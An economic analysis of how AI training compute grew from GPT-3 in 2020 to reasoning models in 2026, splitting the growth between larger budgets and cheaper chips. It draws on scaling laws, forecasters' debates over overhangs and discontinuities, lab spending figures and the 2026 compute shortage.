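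All these shares would be smaller if better methods were also counted as a cause of improvement. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale. If three quarters of the growth in scale came from larger budgets, then larger budgets account for about half of the improvement.

Price-performance improves in spurts, so an average over several years can be a poor guide to any one jump. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips. With compute growing fivefold a year in both periods, better chips would account for 4% of the growth in the slow period and 43% in the fast one. The effect on models comes later and more gradually because labs take time to install new chips and they keep using their old ones. Still, for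 a model trained mainly on Blackwell chips, cheaper computing could account for much more of the growth than the 25% average.

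## GPT-3 in 2020

Language models were still cheap to train at the start of 2020. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's T5-11B had an amortised training cost of roughly $80,000. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented that May, had 175 billion parameters and cost several million dollars to train. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, and it too learned by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text.

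GPT-3 stood out because it could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier language models needed fine-tuning, a second round of training on thousands of labelled examples of each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put between 10 and 100 examples in GPT-3's prompt without changing the network. It then answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark. The best earlier system, which was fine-tuned and could search 21 million documents, got 68.0%. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% against a previous best of 68.0%. But it trailed a fine-tuned version of T5-11B on another question set, Natural Questions, with 29.9% against 36.6%.

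### What the run cost

Counting operations the same way as for AlexNet gives six per parameter per token. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the total is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the GPU rental company Lambda, converted this into dollars. A V100, the NVIDIA chip that OpenAI used, would need 355 years to train GPT-3 at a peak speed of 28 trillion operations a second, which would cost $4.6 million at $1.50 an hour. Most later discussions round this to $5 million. The true cost could be higher, because no chip sustains its peak speed, or lower, because Li left out the V100's tensor cores, special circuits with a peak speed four times higher.

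Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortised hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments, at $4 million, about twice the cost of the final training run. Their range for staff's share of the total cost implies another $2 million to $4 million in pay. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training text, but didn't retrain the model because it would have cost too much.

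### A large step or a small one

How big a step GPT-3 was depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-2's training compute, so the table uses a small version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters instead. The last two columns assume that the price of computing halved every two and a half years, Epoch AI's estimate of the long-run rate.

| Earlier system | Its compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's compute as a multiple | Months before GPT-3 | Implied growth in spending | Budget's share |
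|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of GPT-2's size | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 132 | 15 | 93-fold | 93% |
| T5-11B | 3.3 × 10²² | 9.5 | 7 | 8-fold | 93% |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2 | 31 | none | 0% |

GPT-3 is about as pure a case of higher spending as one could find when compared with other language models. Its compute was also what AlphaGo Zero's budget would have bought two and a half years later. Lohn and Musser report in *AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University report with the same title as OpenAI's post, that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero was 300,000 times.

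The estimated costs support the same conclusion, but less clearly. GPT-3's amortised cost of $2 million is 25 times T5-11B's, a bigger ratio than the table gives, because Google trained T5-11B on its own cheap TPUs. It is also about three times the lowest amortised figure for AlphaGo Zero. At public rental prices, however, GPT-3 cost an eighth as much as AlphaGo Zero's $35 million. Epoch AI now leaves out AlphaGo Zero's practice games, and by that count GPT-3 used 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

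GPT-3 was a smaller step than its parameter count suggested. It had ten times as many parameters as the previous record holder, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, released only a few months earlier, and 16 times as many as T5-11B. But T5-11B was trained on a trillion tokens, over three times as many as GPT-3, so the gap in compute between them was smaller than the gap in size.

Part of the improvement on the LAMBADA benchmark also came from a better prompt format, which required no extra spending. When Brown and colleagues put examples in the prompt, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Training that version took 1/66 as much compute as training the full model, or about $70,000 at Li's prices. The format needed a fairly large model to help, though, and it lowered the smallest version's score by almost 20%.

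### A purchase with a predictable return

Four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers had published a reason to spend the money. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

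loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, split optimally between model size and amount of text. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by 11%. The formula gives a loss of 2.25 for the GPT-2 stand-in, at 27.5 petaflop/s-days, and 1.76 for GPT-3, which is 22% lower. The exact losses apply only to the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, so the percentage is a better guide.

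Using 132 times the compute brought only a 22% gain, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that each doubling of model or dataset size removes only a few percent of the loss. But the investment was attractive because a lab could know the gain in advance. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 together took 14% as much compute as the largest, or about $650,000 at Li's prices. A lab could train those first, check that they lay on the curve, and use it to predict the gain from spending another $4.6 million. According to Brown and colleagues, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted early on that a giant model would show continued gains, and used the scaling laws to help choose its size and the amount of data. GPT-3 extended the curve by a factor of 100 in compute and departed from it only slightly, if at all.

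The scaling laws also covered how to divide compute between model size and training text. For 100 times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text, because a larger model learns more from each token. This advice was superseded in 2022, when DeepMind reported two models that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists with almost the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens, in line with Kaplan's advice. Chinchilla performed better with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. OpenAI could therefore have got a stronger model for the same money, so some of the gap between GPT-3 and its successors came from a better split between model size and text.

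A buyer in 2020 could forecast a model's loss quite accurately and still not know whether the model would be able to do arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities* looks at six tasks on which Google's LaMDA models did no better than chance until their training compute passed about 10²² FLOP, even though their loss on those tasks had been improving all along.

OpenAI continued to treat compute as something to buy. In *Three Observations* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, and that one can "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". If so, each equal gain costs ten times as much as the last.

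GPT-3's training text was free. GPT-2 had trained on 40 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop on GPT-3. For GPT-3, OpenAI took 45 terabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes, about 400 billion tokens. These pages made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. Nobody had to label the text, because the model was trained to predict the next token. Training used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, so data didn't limit the run. But the archive was open to every lab, as ImageNet was in 2012, and Google had already used it to train T5. Free text helps explain why GPT-3 was possible, but it gave OpenAI no advantage over Google.

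### Shah and Kokotajlo on jumps in investment

It isn't obvious that GPT-3 was a jump if its loss could have been predicted from a curve. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, discussed this in the comments on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post. The post looks at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judges that 12 had made a big jump at some point. It estimates that about 10% of technologies undergo a large and robust jump, then raises the figure to 30% for AI, partly because GPT-3 "was maybe a discontinuity for language models".

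Shah objected that OpenAI had noticed a scaling law, tested whether it would keep holding, and found that it did, which seemed to Shah "an almost central example of continuous progress". Another commenter replied that the researchers' expectations were irrelevant and that the test should be how far GPT-3 beat the previous best perplexity. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of older text, GPT-3 cut the perplexity from GPT-2's 35.8 to 20.5. That is a 16% fall in loss, less than the 22% that the scaling law gives for web text.

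Shah argued that when a lab gets better results by putting more resources into a predicted trend, any discontinuity must come from the investment. An investment discontinuity differs from a technical one because outsiders can study budgets and judge how likely a sudden increase is. Shah considered AlphaGo an investment discontinuity but thought GPT-3 was neither kind, since spending didn't seem to have jumped either. If there had been a jump for language models, it would have been in 2018 or 2019, and Shah doubted even that.

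Kokotajlo pointed out that several of the jumps in the AI Impacts study of past technologies had come from sudden investment, so excluding such jumps would exclude much of the historical record. Kokotajlo said that Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of AI progress mostly assumed no such jump would happen, and that, as far as Kokotajlo remembered, Cotra hadn't checked whether any major actor might be running a secret Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo also thought perplexity was too narrow a test, because a system matters if it leaps ahead on anything of strategic importance, such as reasoning or writing code, even if its perplexity is on trend. However, Kokotajlo agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in any way that mattered.

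Shah replied that a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that had run for five years would cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of AI projects at the time. At the pace reported in OpenAI's "AI and Compute", that increase amounts to slightly less than four years of progress, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

This calculation looks too reassuring because it compares a ratio of two sums of money with a trend in compute that had already ended in 2018. If the cost of the largest runs grows 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues later estimated, a 10,000-fold increase equals 10.5 years of growth, just over the threshold. Shah's point that such a project is unlikely doesn't depend on this.

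The compute figures for GPT-3 support Shah. Between GPT-1 and T5-11B, the compute used to train language models grew tenfold about every five months. GPT-3 used 9.5 times as much as T5-11B and came seven months later, slightly behind that pace. AlphaGo fits Shah's description less well, because the first version was cheap to train and owed most of its lead to better methods. AlphaGo Zero, on which DeepMind spent many times as much, fits it better.

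### Jones's forecast

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the same facts in July 2020. *Are we in an AI overhang?* argues that labs could already build something orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects 100 times larger within months.

Jones's case began with company budgets. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, a total Jones rounded to $100 billion a year. GPT-3's $5 million cost was 0.005% of that. A model 100 times larger might cost $1 billion or a little more, about 1% of the total. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, which was further from market.

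The second part was the price of hardware. A V100 cost about $10,000 and did about 30 trillion operations a second, so if a lab writes it off over one year, a petaflop/s-day costs roughly $1,000. An RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, cost about $1,000 and did 125 trillion operations a second on its tensor cores, which lowers the price to about $25. At that price GPT-3 would have cost $91,000. Jones took $25 as a lower bound and suspected that other bottlenecks would prevent anyone from getting near it, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

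The 40-fold gap overstates the difference between the two chips, because Jones counted tensor cores for the gaming card but not for the V100. Counting them, a V100 reaches 112 trillion operations a second, which brings its price down to about $245. That leaves an 11-fold gap, most of which comes from NVIDIA's higher margin on data-centre chips. Gaming cards would also have been awkward for a model this size. By Li's count, GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes, and the RTX 2080 Ti had 11 gigabytes of memory, so just storing one copy would have taken 64 cards.

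Jones went through the other obstacles and thought few of them were decisive:

- Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law might break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute.
- A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, but the world's 130 million books alone held more than that.
- Connecting 500,000 V100s would be far harder than connecting 500, and solving that could take longer than a few months.
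- GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could buy up the entire supply.

Nine months later, a commenter observed that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called the post "shrill", and said that reality had "substantially undershot" those fears. Jones now thought a 100-fold increase within 18 months was very unlikely, though a tenfold one was still quite possible. Jones had mistaken an unusual personal reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one, and knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety. Jones still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but that convincing the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than expected.

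The record up to early 2023 bears this out:

| Model | Developer | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 5.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |

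TechSpot's *Microsoft and Nvidia created the world's largest, most powerful language model* reported that the two companies also trained a 530-billion-parameter model in 2021, three times the size of GPT-3, on a supercomputer with 4,480 of NVIDIA's newer A100 chips. Google came closest to Jones's forecast with PaLM, which took almost two years to reach eight times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI, the only lab that had not needed convincing to scale up, reached 67 times GPT-3's compute with GPT-4 after 32 months.

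Jones was roughly right about what companies could afford. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, close to the $1 billion Jones gave for a model 100 times larger than GPT-3. The amortised cost of GPT-4's training run was 20 times GPT-3's, so spending accounts for about 71% of the growth in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The scaling law also held, even though GPT-4 used 24 times the compute at which Jones thought it might break down.

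### Why richer labs held back

One commenter asked Jones why Google, which had invented the Transformer, hadn't already trained something like GPT-3. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows AI, replied that Google's labs didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple networks gain powerful abilities when made big enough. In his view, Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs, was too practical for expensive speculation. DeepMind thought it would have to build general intelligence piece by piece, modeled on the brain, and would spend heavily only once it had a design that scaled, as it had for AlphaZero. OpenAI bet on scaling because it had less money and fewer people and couldn't win by DeepMind's method. Branwen wrote that its rivals could easily afford to copy it but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

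One commenter thought that labs might only learn to train a trillion-parameter model after training one with 100 billion parameters. Another couldn't see what Google would do with GPT-3, which would probably cost far more to run than Gmail's text suggestions, and doubted that many people at Google could approve spending $15 million. Branwen answered that better summaries of web pages and ads ought to be worth billions to Google's search business.

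The hardware evidence favours Branwen's view over the idea that nobody could have trained a model like GPT-3 earlier. In 2018 Facebook trained its Go program on 2,000 V100s, the same type of chip that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Those chips could have done GPT-3's 355 GPU-years of work in about nine weeks in theory, or several months in practice. Facebook would have needed software to split such a large model across many chips, which would have taken considerable work in 2018. But it had the chips and the money two years before GPT-3.

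Branwen's account fits events after 2020 less well. If disbelief in scaling had been the only obstacle, GPT-3 should have removed it, and by 2022 Branwen thought it largely had. Both Google labs had moved "enormously towards scaling", DeepMind faster than Google Brain. Yet DeepMind's largest models used less than twice GPT-3's compute, and Google's largest used eight times as much. Branwen now suspected that management was the bigger constraint, because the two labs seemed unable to turn research into products and their researchers kept leaving for startups. Branwen was also puzzled that Meta was buying large GPU clusters while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, scoffed at scaling.

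## Spending and chip supply after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

The labs became less reluctant to spend after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-3's successors, in November 2022. *An update on AI’s most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached a rate of $1 billion a year at some point in 2023. NVIDIA's AI-related sales more than quadrupled that year, according to Epoch AI.

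The labs' own computing bills rose steeply too. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the computing bill of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's bill has been tripling each year. According to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 in the company's court fight with Elon Musk that it spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026.

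| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | a little under $2 billion (from the trend) | $433 million |
| 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.7 billion (from the trend) |
| 2025 | over $15 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion expected | $8.9 billion in the first half, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |

These bills cover inference for customers as well as research. Epoch AI splits Anthropic's 2025 figure into $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them, deducing the second number from the company's reported profit margin. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, found that less than a third of the $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. So research got most of the computing even as sales multiplied.

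The technology companies that own most of the data centres also spent more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that their capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast nearly $700 billion for the year. By June, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

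The spending has raised the world's AI computing power to, by Epoch AI's estimate, the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the data-centre chip that NVIDIA sold in large numbers from 2023. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Quarterly additions are a better guide to current spending than the total. According to Epoch AI, their growth slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

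If chips gain 1.49-fold a year in performance per dollar, the industry's spending on them must be growing about 1.7-fold a year to produce 2.5-fold growth in new capacity. Capital spending quadrupled in a little under three years, or about 1.65-fold a year, which is close, though it also pays for buildings and power. On this rough estimate, higher spending accounts for about 57% of the growth in new capacity and cheaper chips for 43%. Spending accounts for more of the growth in the largest training runs, about three quarters, because the leading labs' budgets have grown faster than the industry's.

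### Newman's overhang

The best case for cheap resources in this period comes from Steve Newman, in an essay of May 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Newman compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because computers, modems and a worldwide telephone network were already in place. Before ChatGPT, a similar stock of unused potential had built up for AI:

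- Chip factories were a huge industry that was used to surges in demand and could switch from one design to another.
- NVIDIA and others made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, which do the same kind of arithmetic as language models.
- Vast amounts of text existed in digital form.
- Most office work had moved from paper to computers, so software could take it over.

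As a result, Newman writes, the world's supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. That figure is too high. The essay also gives a doubling time of seven months, which would mean growth of about 180-fold by May 2026. At that rate, 1,000-fold growth would have taken nearly six years.

Of the four, only the text was cheap in the sense that mattered for AlexNet. But it was just as free in 2020, when GPT-3 was trained on it, so it can't explain why growth accelerated after 2022.

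Gaming chips are weaker evidence for the cheap-resources explanation than they seem, because labs trained their largest models on data-centre products such as the H100 rather than on gaming cards, despite the price gap that Jones had pointed out. Games contributed an experienced chip designer, a mature programming language and large orders for the factories, which made the H100 possible but not cheap.

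A factory that can switch products still needs buyers. It doesn't sell its chips at a discount, but it lets customers order many more without waiting years for a new plant. In the identity from the first section, this keeps the price of computation from rising when spending does. Some steps of production were less flexible than others. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Logic dies themselves were not a bottleneck. So the switch Newman describes worked well for logic dies but less well for packaging and memory.

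Because much work was already done on computers, AI labs had a ready market, and sales grew quickly once the models were good enough. This gave the labs bigger budgets, but it didn't make training any cheaper.

Newman could fairly reply that no budget would have been enough without this industry. Someone with $700 billion in 1990 couldn't have bought anything like 20 million H100s, so the existing factories were necessary. But they had been there for years before 2022, and the change came when people started placing orders. Newman's second cause is a feedback loop in which success brings OpenAI and Anthropic more investment, customers and staff. That loop depends on money, so the essay conflicts less with the budget explanation than its title suggests.

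### The compute crunch

By the spring of 2026 the spare capacity was running out. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that people at several labs feared they had bought too little computing capacity, and that supply limits would have stopped a company from overspending even if it had wanted to. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, and moved the chips to other work. Anthropic cut its customers' usage quotas at peak hours.

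Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure the gap by estimating how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips, NVIDIA's newest generation, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. There were 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Running a model has two stages. The chip first reads the whole input at once, limited by its arithmetic speed. It then writes the answer one token at a time, limited by its memory speed, because it must fetch the model's parameters and its record of the conversation from memory for each token. Providers overlap the stages, reading one customer's input while another's answer waits for data from memory. Epoch AI calculated the time for each stage, then adjusted the result to fit 111 real tests, in which chips reached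 about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

The answer depends heavily on the length of the input:

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output the chips could produce |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Long inputs matter because agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, reread a growing record of what they have done. Epoch AI estimated demand by supposing that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta, or as heavily as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to. That would take between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. In the middle row of the table, which is typical for coding agents, the chips could have met even the high estimate, but with a margin of only 50%.

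The growth rates are more worrying. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers had both grown about tenfold in a year, while capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. If those rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple every year, and demand from coding agents would overtake the figure in the middle row after five months to three years.

This comparison is flawed because the tenfold growth is in tokens that providers actually produced, so they must have had enough chips to produce them. If output grew three times as fast as capacity, providers must have had idle chips, moved chips from research, or switched to models that need less computing per token. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the tokens, and thinks smaller, more efficient ones may have made much of the growth possible. So the figures don't show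 that demand for large models was growing tenfold. Supply has also improved a little since. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown almost twice as much as raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

Prices are better evidence of a shortage than these growth rates. Newman reports that rents for H100s had been falling as the chips aged, but then began to rise sharply even though the design was four years old. People had expected such chips to be worth replacing after three to five years. Memory also became more expensive. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. Newman cites an analyst's forecast that AI would use most of the world's production of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in 2026 and 69% of it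 in 2027. Laptop and phone prices were already rising.

### What rising prices do to the split

If computing gets more expensive while labs use more of it, lower prices can't be the reason for the increase. In the logarithmic split, the price rise counts as a negative contribution, so the budget's share of the growth exceeds 100%.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows how. In its filing for a stock market listing, quoted by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company gave the cost of computing under short-term commitments as $5.0 billion, about half its quarterly bill, and said that it "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts. Suppose the premium was 50%. The $5 billion then bought what $3.3 billion would have bought at contract prices, and the whole $10 billion bought $8.3 billion worth.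 Compared with an average quarter in the first half of the year, at $4.45 billion, spending rose 2.2-fold but computing only 1.9-fold. Money's share is 129%, and dearer computing takes back the other 29%. (The premium is invented, and the sum assumes that Anthropic paid contract prices for everything in the first half.)

Higher rents don't affect everyone. A lab that signed long contracts early, as OpenAI did, still pays the old price. New chips also still do more arithmetic per dollar than the ones they replace, but rents can rise anyway because they depend on current demand as well as on what a chip cost to make. Axios could therefore report that computing costs were plummeting, thanks to better chips and software, in the same spring that Newman reported soaring rents.

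It's also unclear whether the shortage has lasted. Late in 2026, The Information ran a banner above its article *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) for another story, about unsold NVIDIA servers and falling rental rates. Epoch AI still reported that demand exceeded supply in an overview of AI chips updated on November 18. Both could be true if buyers want the newest chips but not the older servers, though that is a guess. If rents keep falling, the price term will turn positive again, and the 2026 shortage will look temporary.

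### Does efficiency raise spending?

Larger budgets and lower prices may not be separate causes, although this report has treated them that way so far. When something gets cheaper, people often buy more of it, sometimes so much more that their total spending rises.

In early 2025, many commentators concluded that labs would need fewer chips, because the Chinese lab DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the computing used for comparable models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

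Epoch AI published an essay that agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not with the argument. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces energy use, and more economical cars mostly just save their owners money. In water markets, efficiency has often raised consumption. No general law settles it, so the essay turns to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch towards something when its price falls relative to other things. For a product that is a small part of the economy, this is nearly the same as the ordinary price elasticity of demand, e, and the effect on spending is simple:

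new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − e)

If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, halving the price leads people to buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less.

The essay gives two reasons to expect a high elasticity for AI. First, a better method usually makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same computing produces a stronger model. DeepSeek's main improvements should work at larger scales too, unlike distillation (training a small model on a large one's output), which mostly helps followers catch up. Second, cheaper AI can replace other things that businesses pay for, above all labour. Pay makes up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so if AI could do all human work, spending on computing hardware would have room to rise a hundredfold.

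As the price of computing fell, spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000. Then the share fell, although prices kept falling, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Spending on AI could also fall as a share of GDP once everyone has a model good enough for routine tasks. The essay's main evidence about AI itself is that spending rose more than a thousandfold while methods improved about threefold a year. So better methods don't always cut spending, but they may not have caused the rise, since investors could have been responding to ChatGPT's popularity.

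Spending since the essay at least fits its prediction. OpenAI's expected bill for 2026 is more than three times its bill for 2025. There is also some evidence from customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. But the new models were also better, so customers may have been paying for quality.

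If the essay is right, the split overstates money's share. In the newest figures for training runs, spending grows 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. If e is again 1.5, cheaper chips alone would raise spending 1.22-fold a year. Attributing that part to chips instead of money lowers money's share from 76% to 64%. Cheaper chips can't explain 2026, though, when Anthropic's bill more than doubled in a quarter while it was paying extra for half its computing. Any efficiency that drove spending that year must have come from better methods or from chips ordered earlier.

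### Revenue pays for the next budget

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 with investors' money. Since then, revenue from AI models has begun to fund the development of new ones. You and Bye estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. (The total isn't quite consistent, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share.) You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing, which produces better AI.

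Anthropic already nearly covers its spending with revenue. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter and spent nearly $10 billion on computing. OpenAI, by contrast, spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), and The Information expects it to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026.

Both companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing, and by July the figure had risen to $856 billion, as Stan reported in September. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, of which $448 billion falls before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. That $448 billion averages about $105 billion a year, one and a half times what Anthropic would earn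 in a year at its third-quarter rate. Many of the computing contracts run for years, but customers mostly pay for what they use and could leave.

Lenders cover much of the difference. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's build-out found that institutional investors lend the money up front, while Google and the chip company Broadcom make the later payments more dependable. It concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But the loans depend on people believing that revenue will keep rising, and the rise may be slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. You and Bye describe an earlier slowdown at OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT came out and then only threefold in 2024. They think coding agents may have caused a similar spurt. If frontier AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the world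 economy in about six years, so either growth will slow before then or AI will have transformed the economy.

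## Reasoning models, agent teams and faster pretraining, 2024 to 2026

Much of the new money did not go into ever larger versions of GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Its successor, o3, followed in April 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares o3 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of the year before. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, so they were about equally good at predicting text. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o3 scored 149. (Epoch AI's own table gives o3 a slightly lower 147.)

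Models without reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 20 to 22 points would have taken about three and a half years, but OpenAI made it in 11 months. That put o3 about two and a half years ahead of the trend, slightly less than AlexNet was by a similar calculation.

### A cheap new stage of training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then trains it further by trial and error. The lab gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths question or a program that has to pass tests. The model writes many attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The adjusted model then tries again. Most of the computing goes into writing the attempts, just as most of AlphaGo Zero's went into playing games against itself.

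The reinforcement learning stage cost very little at first. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and reported in *Nature* that September that this stage had cost $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. V3, the model R1 started from, had taken 2.8 million GPU-hours, so reinforcement learning added about 5%. Epoch AI had estimated $1 million and 20%, three to four times too high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that no company was yet spending much on this stage, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

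The $294,000 does not cover the expensive model that this cheap stage apparently had to start from. DeepSeek first tried the method on much smaller models and got no real improvement on competition mathematics.

OpenAI then scaled the method up quickly. It said that o3 had used ten times the training compute of o1, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) takes this to mean only the compute used for reinforcement learning. The full version of o1 came out four months before o3, and tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, while total training compute grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI pointed out that this couldn't last, because reinforcement learning would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs in their entirety and would then have to grow at their pace, perhaps as early as 2026. If reinforcement learning started at 5% of pretraining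 compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would reach the same amount of pretraining compute in a little over five months. In July 2025 xAI said that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

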